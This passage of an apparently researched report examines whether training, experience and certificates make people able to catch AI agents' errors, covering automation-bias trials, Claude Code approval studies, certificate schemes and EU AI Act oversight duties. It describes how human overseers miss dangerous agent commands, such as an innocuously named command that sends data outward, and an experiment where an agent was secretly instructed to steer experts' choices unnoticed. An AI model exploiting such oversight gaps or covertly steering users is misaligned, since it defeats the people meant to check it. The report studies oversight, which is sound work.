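If a court asked the home insurer for that evidence, the insurer would probably start with the supervisor's training record and her years in claims. Experiments only partly support relying on either. Knowing the field protects people somewhat, and seeing a machine fail during training can make them check it more. But doctors who had taken a course on AI still followed its mistakes, and so did specialists with long careers. Most of the experiments also didn't compare similar people with and without the training, which is the comparison an employer would want.

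### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical sources. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to get error-free recommendations and the other half to get recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors then graded the physicians' reasoning without knowing who was in which group.

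The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the faulty cases by about 28 points on average.

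Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read the faulty recommendations may therefore have been larger than the average effect across all participants.

Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. But even after 20 hours of general training, including practice in critical evaluation, these physicians were still far from reliable at catching wrong AI advice. The cases were also fictitious, and half the advice in the second group was wrong. A system in real use makes fewer errors, and people tend to miss errors more often when there are fewer of them.

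Such courses may still help in other ways. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors gain more from a language model when they also get training in AI. That would be a good reason to run the course, but doctors can gain more from a model that is usually right without getting better at catching its errors.

### What did help

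A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), had a more encouraging result. Seventy-two physicians, again all with AI training, diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians saw the advice alone. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings and lights from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

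Changing the screen produced this gain, in addition to any effect of the training. The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the coloured lights. The lights also depend on the other models detecting ChatGPT's errors. If all the models make the same mistake, the physician sees a green light beside it and has even less reason to check.

Experiments that varied the training itself date from before language models. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced failures of the aid during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice than those who had not. This supports training people on actual mistakes instead of only telling them that mistakes occur. However, people who check more don't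 always catch more errors, and 24 people are too few to establish how much less often people trained this way would follow false advice.

The obvious next experiment is to measure how many errors a group of supervisors catches, train a randomly chosen half to oversee a particular AI system, and then measure both halves again. None of the trials with language models or agents described here did this.

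### Years in the profession

Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians to judge from knee scans whether a ligament was torn. The clinicians read 200 knees both with and without help from an image-reading AI, of a kind that predates today's language models, so each clinician served as their own comparison.

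With the AI's help, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, cutting their errors from about 128 to 36 in every 1,000 readings. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the remaining errors, or about 16 in every 1,000 readings, to automation bias, which they found among clinicians at every level of expertise. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, rightly uses the 45.5% as an example of oversight failing, but readers who see only that figure might not realize that the clinicians would have done much worse without the AI.

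A study of mammograms shows more clearly how much experience helps. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each image, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

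| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally when the AI's suggestions were good, so an employer observing their ordinary work would have had little reason to prefer the most experienced radiologists. When the suggestions were bad, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, though they still got most of these images wrong. Moderate experience helped very little. Because experience can't be randomly assigned, some of the very experienced group's advantage may come from who stays in the profession.

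Highly skilled people can even have more to lose from using a tool. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer tool that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used it. Six people are weak evidence for a general rule. But when the tool fails to mark a difficult cancer, it can do little harm to the accuracy of a reader who would have missed that cancer anyway.

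All of these doctors reviewed one finished recommendation at a time, but a supervisor of agents also has to decide when to check the agents' work.

### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time of the study, the agent asked permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

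Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. New users, with about ten sessions, interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it next stops.

People who let an agent run without approving each action interrupt it more often because they have changed how they supervise. They no longer refuse bad actions at the prompt, so they have to stop work already under way. The claims supervisor would show the same pattern if she stopped approving each payment and instead paused the agents whenever the day's average looked strange.

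Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring and suggests that experienced users may have better instincts for when to step in. That is possible, and the figures are evidence against the idea that these users simply stop paying attention. But Anthropic didn't count the agent's errors, so we don't know what share of them users caught. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough to carry on alone. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to stay, and some may have trusted it from the beginning.

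A second study of the same product, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at whether the work succeeded. It covers about 400,000 sessions, in which Claude rated each user's expertise at the task in hand. A session was a "verified success" if it achieved its goal and left hard evidence of this, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or above did so in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices recovered to a verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%.

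Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so this evidence suggests that a supervisor needs a working grasp of the subject more than mastery. Knowing the subject also mattered more than being a programmer. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, compared with about 26% for everyone else.

These results are somewhat circular, however. Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so catching the agent's mistakes would itself have made a person count as more expert. A successful session may also contain errors that neither the user nor the tests caught.

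### A game of approving and blocking

One software developer built a browser game that counts missed errors. Players had to approve or block an agent's commands under time pressure. Some commands were routine, and others would have wrecked the computer or sent its passwords to a stranger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev, 2026) reports results from more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions.

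The average player missed about a third of the threats. Players missed 11.7% of openly destructive commands, but 35% of those that opened files outside the agent's task, such as the file where a developer keeps cloud passwords. The most dangerous command in practice had an innocent name, "analyze", and ran whatever instructions the project had stored under that name. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though they could see in the agent's log, just above the approval prompt, that these instructions would send data to an outside address.

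They also blocked many safe commands. For example, 45% blocked a command that cleared out old files before a new build. About 35% of players caught every threat, but a player could do that by blocking everything. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five of the safe commands.

The players chose to take part, many of them after reading about the game on a forum for programmers. The time limit encouraged haste, about a third of the commands were threats, and one person could play many times. The developer who published the results says this is "not an academic study". The results don't compare players by training or experience. Players did improve over the first few commands, but they got worse towards the end, which might reflect fatigue or panic as time ran out.

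### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A training course may raise people's detection rate without making them better at telling good work from bad. If it tells them how often AI goes wrong, they may simply reject more of everything, like players who block everything.

Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A person who guesses has a d′ of zero, however suspicious she is. Suppose the claims supervisor takes a course, and her employer tests her before and after it on a day's 240 decisions, 15 of them wrong:

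- Before: she catches 9 of the 15 errors (60%) and rejects 9 of the 225 sound decisions (4%). Her d′ is 0.25 + 1.75 = 2.00.
- After: she catches 12 of the errors (80%) and rejects 45 of the sound decisions (20%). Her d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68.

She now catches more errors, but she is slightly worse at telling wrong settlements from right ones. If a missed error costs £200 and a false alarm £5, as before, the daily cost of her mistakes still falls from £1,245 to £825, which might please the insurer. But the insurer could have got the same result without paying for a course, by telling her to reject more settlements. If the handlers then complain about the 36 extra files a day, she may well go back to her old habits.

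### Repetition without feedback

Anthropic ran a more controlled version of the approval task, with much worse results. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

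Anthropic published this in August 2026, when it replaced such prompts with an automated check as the default for many users, so it had an interest in showing that people do the job badly. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster and more careless than the rest. Even so, if practice at approving commands made people better at it, the rate should have risen rather than fallen from 17% to 5%.

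One likely reason is that a tester who approved the dangerous command saw nothing go wrong. Cigna's medical directors were in much the same position, because they would rarely have heard about their mistakes. Without that feedback, a supervisor can spend years approving an agent's work and learn mainly that approving it causes no trouble. The experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, by contrast, had learned to judge mammograms before they were given AI suggestions.

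### Experts who don't notice the influence

Some of a supervisor's decisions have no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) studied such decisions with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. Each worked with Claude Code for about an hour to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice programme.

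On the way they faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options. The agent had instructions, hidden from the participants, to make the best honest case for one option, chosen by coin flip. Participants chose that option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Among people who had already made up their minds, the agent's lean raised the likelihood of switching sides by 53 percentage points.

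Afterwards, 77% of them repeated the AI agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar, older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The estate agents relied on the false prices as much as the students did. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents said they had relied on the property itself.

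The AI experiment doesn't measure error detection, because both options were reasonable. Nobody made a mistake by following the agent, and a good argument should persuade people some of the time. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which makes the registration a weaker safeguard. But the coin flip makes it hard to explain the 86% by anything except the agent's influence. An employer will therefore learn little by asking supervisors whether they think for themselves, even if the supervisors are honest experts.

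### Does working with AI wear the skill away?

If knowledge of the field is the best protection against AI errors, a supervisor has reason to worry about losing it. The best-known evidence on this risk comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of a doctor's skill is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

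Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Their paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compares colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors working without the tool missed adenomas in about 6 more of every 100 patients than before.

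The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool. The patients may have changed, or the doctors may have become busier. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own a few months earlier. This suggests that something besides loss of skill had changed. The study is a serious warning, but it can't establish that AI caused the whole decline or how long it lasted.

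*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment on people who were still learning. In it, 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a code library that was new to them, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for those who had worked alone. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a supervisor of coding agents most needs. The assistant did not save a clearly measurable amount of time.

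Some participants who used the assistant did well, especially those who asked it for explanations as well as code. But they chose to work that way, so they may have been keener learners to begin with. The test covered a single session and was given immediately afterwards, and the assistant answered questions but did not act on its own. The study shows people failing to acquire a skill, but it provides little evidence about whether an experienced programmer would lose one. Anthropic published the work and had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

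*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), based on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and 53 interviews, reports that some of the company's own staff similarly feared losing the skills they need to check Claude's work. These are opinions, but they come from people who had used such tools longer than almost anyone.

How much this matters depends on what the employer wants from supervision. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when a system fails from detecting its errors while it runs. The colonoscopy study is most relevant to taking over, since the doctors were working without the tool. If the insurer's AI agents go down after a storm, the supervisor and her four handlers will have to settle burst-pipe claims by hand, perhaps for the first time in a year. The programmers' results matter more for the new recruit, who has never settled a claim alone and may one day have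 the supervisor's job.

### What a training record shows

A record of completed training shows that the supervisor attended and perhaps passed a quiz. This has some value, because she should know how to pause an agent and whom to call, and her employer can't reasonably blame her for not using a control that nobody had shown her.

But all 22 physicians in the group that scored 73.3% could have produced the same record as the 22 who scored 84.9%. The groups differed in whether the advice they received happened to be wrong. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that outsiders can see only that an employer assigned and trained someone, and calls this "a poor proxy" for being able to overrule a system. Gaube and colleagues still list who is qualified to oversee AI among the questions researchers have to answer.

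Years of service are somewhat more informative to an employer, at least when the supervisor spent them doing the work herself. Dratsch's results suggest that this experience could double her chance of rejecting a bad recommendation, but that she might still accept most bad ones. Years spent approving an agent's output are less informative unless somebody told her which approvals were wrong.

A more useful record would name the system and the task, and give the date of the test, the number of errors the supervisor faced, how many she caught, and how many sound decisions she rejected. The date matters because the insurer may later replace its agents with a new version that fails in different ways. The supervisor may also be worse at settling a claim after a year of reading the agents' proposals than she was on the day of the test.

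## Which certificates exist, and why has none become the standard?

A certificate from an outside body could save the insurer the work of compiling such a record. Several companies sell certificates in managing or overseeing AI agents, but by December 2026 none was widely recognized. None seems to require a candidate to catch an agent's mistake or stop an agent while it is working.

### Certificates in supervising agents

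The closest match to the claims supervisor's job is the AI Agent Manager certificate, which Certiprof, a certification company in Miami, launched in June. Certiprof (2026) called it the world's first certificate for people who manage, supervise and govern AI agents. The syllabus, much of which is relevant to her job, covers governance, monitoring and risk, redesigning work for teams of people and agents, ethics and regulation, and measuring the effect on the business.

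The exam is less convincing. According to Certiprof's product page, *AI Agent Manager Professional Certification (AIAM™)*, candidates answer 40 multiple-choice questions online in an hour, with a remote invigilator. They need no experience or training, and the voucher costs $200. Multiple-choice questions can test whether a manager knows that an agent needs a spending limit, but they are a poor test of whether she would notice last year's excess on the ninetieth claim of the afternoon, because a question about an error alerts her to it.

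The product page gives the pass mark as 80% and also as 28 correct answers out of 40, which is 70%. It carries a notice that the description was generated by AI and "reviewed for accuracy". A person may well have made the mistake, but a supervisor of agents should catch this kind of inconsistency.

101 Blockchains, a training company, advertises its Certified AI Agents Manager as the world's first accredited certification in the field. Candidates complete a hands-on assignment and give a presentation as well as taking an exam, but most of the course is about how agents work and how to build them. The accreditation comes from the CPD Certification Service, which assesses courses for continuing professional development, so it is not evidence that people who pass can supervise an agent.

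The title of Tonex's *Certified Human-AI Oversight Professional (CHAIOP)* sounds even closer. Its learning objectives include understanding the principles of oversight and analysing the role of human operators, but the course description doesn't mention an exam. The US government's cybersecurity agency lists the course in its training catalogue, and an employer could mistake that listing for an endorsement.

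Short online courses also issue certificates. *Supervising AI Agents*, from the training site findskill.ai, has eight lessons totalling two hours. It sensibly teaches managers to choose tasks for an agent, decide where a person must approve its work, review the output and respond to incidents. It also promises that they will be able to catch a confident but wrong output in a 60-second review. Learners get the certificate by finishing the lessons and passing quizzes, without anyone checking that they can do such a review. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, faulty advice misled the physicians even though they had more than 12 minutes per case.

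Established testing and research bodies offer certificates in related subjects. In Germany, Fraunhofer's *Certificate "Human-AI Teaming" (Foundation Level)* covers usability standards, ergonomics and usability testing of generative AI. That would help whoever designs the supervisor's screen more than the supervisor. Human oversight is one exam topic in Fraunhofer's *Data Scientist Specialized in the EU AI Act*. TÜV NORD, a German inspection and testing company, offers a certificate for AI managers that includes a practical exam and must be renewed.

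No testing body appears to offer a certificate for a "human oversight officer". The nearest title is in *AI Officer Training*, a three-day course from the French software certifier INFOCERT, held in Paris in October 2026. INFOCERT points out that organisations using AI need a competent person with the authority to oversee it. Its course teaches participants to map legal duties, analyse ethical dilemmas and audit projects, but not to check an agent's work.

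### The better-known certificates

Employers are more likely to have heard of certificates in governing, auditing and building AI systems. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers the *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* certificate, which covers how AI works, its effects, and the laws and frameworks that apply to it. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, offers certificates in AI audit and AI security management to people who already hold certain professional qualifications. Other bodies train auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for an organisation's AI policies and procedures.

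The AI companies mostly examine people who build agents. GadgetBond's *Google Cloud launches the new Professional Agentic Architect certification* (2026) reports that Google's certificate, launched in November, combines a supervised exam with hands-on development labs. NVIDIA expects candidates to have one or two years' experience in AI roles and to have worked on agents in real use. Amazon, Anthropic and Salesforce also have exams. In *AI Certification 2026*, Aleinikov (2026) sorts the market into four bands and argues that only one will match a given person's job.

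| Issuer and certificate | What the issuer examines | Form of exam | Practical task | Renewal | Must the candidate catch an agent's error or overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP, AI governance | AI basics, law, responsible governance | Multiple choice | None | Every two years, with continuing education | No |
| ISACA, AI audit and AI security | Auditing AI systems; managing their security | Multiple choice | None | Yearly continuing education | No |
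| Various bodies, ISO/IEC 42001 auditor | Whether an organisation's AI procedures meet the standard | Usually a written exam after a course | Often audit exercises during the course | Varies | No; the auditor looks for faults in procedures |
| Google Cloud and NVIDIA, agent building | Designing, building and running agents | Invigilated exam; Google adds labs | Google: building agents | NVIDIA: every two years, by retaking the exam | Not an advertised part |
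| Certiprof, AI Agent Manager | Governing, monitoring and measuring agents | 40 multiple-choice questions | None | Every year | No |
| findskill.ai, *Supervising AI Agents* | Delegation, checkpoints, review, incidents | Quizzes | Learners draft a supervision plan | None advertised | No |

One technical certificate does include supervision. GitHub, the software-hosting company, is trialling an Agentic AI Developer exam for people who supervise agents with GitHub's controls and evaluate their output using automated scans. Because the exam is tied to one platform and one kind of work, an employer might learn more from it than from a general certificate. It would not help the insurer, whose supervisor doesn't write software.

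Someone could pass two exams on the EU's AI Act and still be a supervisor in name only, because they test knowledge of duties rather than the ability to carry them out. In a sample question from EXIN, a Dutch exam company, candidates identify the measure a compliance officer should *not* consider when her firm buys a high-risk system. iSQI's *A4Q AI Compliance (EU AI Act)* offers optional practical exercises but leaves them out of its 40-question exam.

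### What a sound certificate requires

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people in any occupation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) published the standard's third edition in March, and certifiers have 36 months to adopt it, according to the accreditation body IAS (2026). The details here come from the draft ISO (2025) circulated a year earlier. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* describes the revision as mainly adding rules on certifiers' own use of AI, updating terms and explaining how the parts fit together, so the draft should be a good guide to the rest of the standard.

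A certifier has to begin with an analysis of the job. Experts identify the tasks needed to do the job well and the competence each task takes, then confirm that the exam covers them. For the claims supervisor, one task might be noticing that several agents are working from an outdated document. Employers, certified people and others with a significant interest must be fairly represented, and none may dominate. Certiprof says that practitioners contributed to its scheme and that the scheme is based on research by Srinivasan and Wei in *Harvard Business Review*, but an article can only inform a job analysis, not replace it.

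The exam must also be valid and reliable. The draft defines validity as evidence that an assessment measures what it is meant to. A valid exam for the claims supervisor would need wrong settlements hidden among sound ones, because finding the wrong ones is her job. Reliability means that scores stay consistent across places, examiners and versions of the exam. Consistency is harder to achieve with agents, which may behave differently each time they run. An examiner could record one run and show it to every candidate, but the candidates could not then pause the agents and deal with the consequences.

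The standard treats selling both training and certificates as a threat to impartiality, but allows a certifier to do both if it keeps them separate. The certifier must not suggest that buying its course makes the exam easier, or require its own course when an equivalent exists. The person who decides whether to certify a candidate must not have trained or examined them. Certiprof sells study material, a practice exam and the real exam as a package, but its arrangement could comply because candidates don't have to take a course. Findskill.ai's course is the only route to its certificate.

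AI companies have a further conflict of interest. They know more than anyone about how their agents fail, but they also sell them, and an exam that focused on those failures could hurt sales.

Renewal has to confirm that a person is still competent. When setting the renewal interval, the certifier must consider changes in technology and the harm an incompetent person could do. NVIDIA certificate holders renew by retaking the exam. Certiprof certificate holders go through a yearly "renewal process" that Certiprof doesn't explain on its product page.

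An accreditation body can check whether a certifier meets all these requirements. None of the certificates in supervising agents described above advertises accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024. Fraunhofer states that its Human-AI Teaming certificate follows the standard but is outside the area for which Fraunhofer is accredited. Certiprof says its certificate is "aligned" with frameworks from ISO and others, which is a much weaker assurance than accreditation because it doesn't require any outside review.

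The new rules on AI also apply to certifiers. A certifier that uses AI to mark exams, for example, must provide human oversight and make sure its staff are competent to carry it out, even though no recognised certificate exists for that skill.

### Two draft standards on human oversight

A certifier could skip some of this work if an international standard set out what a supervisor of AI must be able to do. Two standards on human oversight are on the way, but both mainly cover what organisations should do.

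ISO/IEC 42105 will give organisations of every type guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems at every stage of a system's life. ISO (2025) opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft on 24 November, and the German consultation on ISO's text closed on 16 February 2026. The draft does not appear to have reached a later stage by early December. Because the standard is guidance, it would not by itself require employers to test anyone.

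The European draft, prEN 18229-3, is more specific. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 7 August with comments due by 7 October, and no final version seems to have appeared since. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. DIN lists chapters on how quickly a person must react, what happens when the overseer is overloaded, testing for automation bias, and functions for disregarding, overriding or reversing an output. These should help the insurer's vendor build agents that a person can stop, but they don't amount to a standard for that person.

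Only one heading in the European draft concerns competency, and it covers people who manually review remote biometric identification, such as a camera system's match between a passer-by and a face on a list. The drafters may have found competence easier to define there because the system and the task are both narrow. An AI agent, by contrast, could handle insurance claims in one company and laboratory data in another.

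European standard-writers have already defined competence for a different AI job, that of AI ethicist. BSI's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026) describes EN 18274, which sets out the knowledge, skills and attitudes the job requires. The standard took effect in Estonia on 17 August 2026, according to *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026) from EVS, the national standards body. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006, which is for bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO also lists an early-stage project on teams of people and machines, but like ISO/IEC 42006 it is aimed at organisations, covering how they should set up such teams.

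Even a finished standard could lead to weak tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects future checks to fall between simple checklists and experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. One of its sample checklist items is that the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to overtrust AI. An auditor can check this quickly, but a supervisor can satisfy it without ever catching an error. A later version, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, acknowledges that realistic tests take far more resources and have to fit the context, and that it is unclear when they need updating.

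### Why no certificate has become the standard

Certificate sellers disagree about what the job is. Certiprof's agent manager governs agents, while much of 101 Blockchains' agent manager course teaches people to build them. INFOCERT's AI officer handles ethics and compliance, and graduates of Fraunhofer's human-AI teaming course test interfaces. PECB's *Certified Artificial Intelligence Manager Candidate Handbook* (2026) adds another management title. An employer who advertised for "a certified AI manager" could receive applications from people trained for very different jobs.

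Even with an agreed job description, supervisory skill depends heavily on the system and the task. Ryo, in the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, can spot a faulty leg plot because he knows how flies walk, but he would probably approve an insurance claim that used last year's excess. ISO/IEC 17024 can accommodate this because it requires every certificate to state which functions its holder can perform competently. But few people would buy a certificate that covered only burst-pipe claims handled by one vendor's agents, and one broad enough to sell widely would reveal little about the holder's ability to supervise those claims.

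The systems also change faster than most professions do. IAPP added material to its exam in February 2026. *The Agentic AI Certification Landscape*, a newsletter article by rickhigh, reports that Microsoft retired two of its AI exams on 30 June and replaced them. It also describes a market splintering between vendors. If the insurer's vendor updates its agents every few months, even a one-year certificate will last longer than the version its holder trained on.

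Nobody appears to have shown that people who pass any of these exams catch more agent errors at work than people who fail. How much this matters depends on how many unsuitable candidates pass. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of every 100 candidates can supervise agents well, and that 90% of those 50 pass:

- If 60% of the others pass too, the certificate holders are 45 good supervisors and 30 poor ones. An employer who hires one has a 60% chance of getting a good one, against 50% for a candidate picked at random.
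- If only 20% of the others pass, there are 45 good and 10 poor ones, and the chance rises to 82%.

An exam that predicts performance at work and one that doesn't could have the same syllabus and invigilation. An employer could tell which one she was paying for only by comparing exam results with how people later perform in the job, which is expensive. Certifiers have little commercial reason to pay for that comparison while candidates buy the certificate anyway.

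Regulators also create little demand for certificates. According to Linklaters' *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers*, the European Commission's guidance on AI literacy doesn't require firms to issue certificates, and an internal record of attendance is enough. That guidance concerns general knowledge of AI rather than the ability to overrule a system, but it gives employers little reason to insist on one certificate over another.

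The UK government met a similar difficulty with people who evaluate AI systems on behalf of others, such as auditors and testers. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, first proposed a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and left a professional certification or registration scheme for later. That is roughly the order ISO/IEC 17024 would suggest, with the job defined before anyone writes the exam. A scheme for these evaluators would still not certify the claims supervisor, who uses a system every day instead of evaluating it for a client.

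### Should there be a common credential?

The deputy on the claims team, who catches nearly all the agents' mistakes, has the most to gain from a common credential. If he applies for a job elsewhere, his only evidence of his skill is his present employer's word. A credential would give him proof of his own, but only of the skills that transfer, such as knowing how agents fail, how to brief them and how to contain an error. His next employer would still have to find out whether he can judge its own agents' work.

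Small firms also have a good reason to want a certificate. A large insurer can pay specialists to build a test from its old claims. A broker with five staff probably can't, but it can afford a $200 exam. Certiprof's chief executive, Ismael Ramírez, says organisations are handing AI governance to managers "with no formal framework", which fairly describes many small firms. Still, the exam is worth buying only if it measures competence, and a broker who relies on a poor one may do less checking of her own than she would have without it.

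An outside examiner is also independent of the employer. Cigna had a strong incentive to regard its medical directors' reviews as adequate, and a company that tests its own supervisors may set a standard they are sure to meet. But certifiers earn money from candidates, who prefer exams they can pass. A certifier that charges for each retake, as Certiprof does, also earns money when candidates fail. Certifiers may therefore be tempted to make exams too easy or too hard. Accreditation can restrain both temptations, which is one reason its absence matters here.

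Opponents of a common credential worry most that it could falsely assure a court, a customer or the supervisor herself that someone is catching the errors. Green raises the same objection to human oversight policies. Supporters can reply that employers already rely on attendance records, which are worse, and that an honest issuer would state the certificate's limits, but this reply holds only if employers read them.

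A credential can also shut out capable people. An experienced claims handler may be able to recognise a wrong settlement but have no money or time for a course, and the problem would grow if employers or insurers began to demand the certificate. ISO/IEC 17024 forbids undue financial and membership barriers, and an exam without prerequisites, like Certiprof's, lets more people apply. Any exam is meant to exclude some people, however. This is hard to justify only if those people would have supervised as well as the ones who passed, and nobody yet has the data to rule that out.

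Rapid ageing is easier to deal with, at least in part. A certifier could shorten the certificate's life, require a fresh practical test after major changes, or examine only knowledge that lasts. The first two options raise costs for the small firms that a common credential was supposed to help. The third would be useful but, much like a driving theory test, wouldn't show that a person can do the work in practice.

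Much of this disagreement depends on how far the skill of catching errors carries over from one system to another. A certifier could test this by giving the same supervisors two unfamiliar systems whose work contains known mistakes and comparing their scores on each. If those who did well on one also did well on the other, a single practical exam could serve many employers. Otherwise, a common exam could still cover general knowledge, but each employer would have to test the rest on its own agents, much as aviation authorities license pilots for particular types of aircraft.

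## What do laws and official guidance require of the person who oversees?

Several laws require the person overseeing an AI system to be competent, but none of the main texts in the EU, Britain, the United States or Singapore requires an exam. Each employer decides what competence means for its own system. The laws also cover fewer supervisors than one might expect, and the best-known one may not cover the claims supervisor.

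### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. For the claims team's agents, the software vendor would be the provider and the insurer would be the deployer.

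Article 14 is about what the provider has to build. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
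- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

This is a requirement for the product, although it reads like a job description. A vendor could supply a clear display and a working stop button, and the insurer could still give them to someone who doesn't know when to stop the agents. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, because faulty advice still misled the AI-trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

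Article 26(2) of the Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not define any of these. Its preamble mentions an adequate level of AI literacy as part of competence, but not knowledge of the field, which in the experiments gave people some of the best protection against AI errors.

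Article 26(2) lists competence and training separately, so a training record alone shouldn't satisfy it. A deputy who needs a director's approval to pause an agent would lack the required authority, however well he spots mistakes. A reviewer with 1.2 seconds per case could argue that she lacks the required support, if support includes time. But Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so an employer could argue that staffing is its own decision.

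The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which a system matches a person's face or other features to a database, often from a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

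Suppose each of the two checkers catches 80% of wrong matches and rejects 8% of right ones, the same rates as the claims supervisor. If they judge independently:

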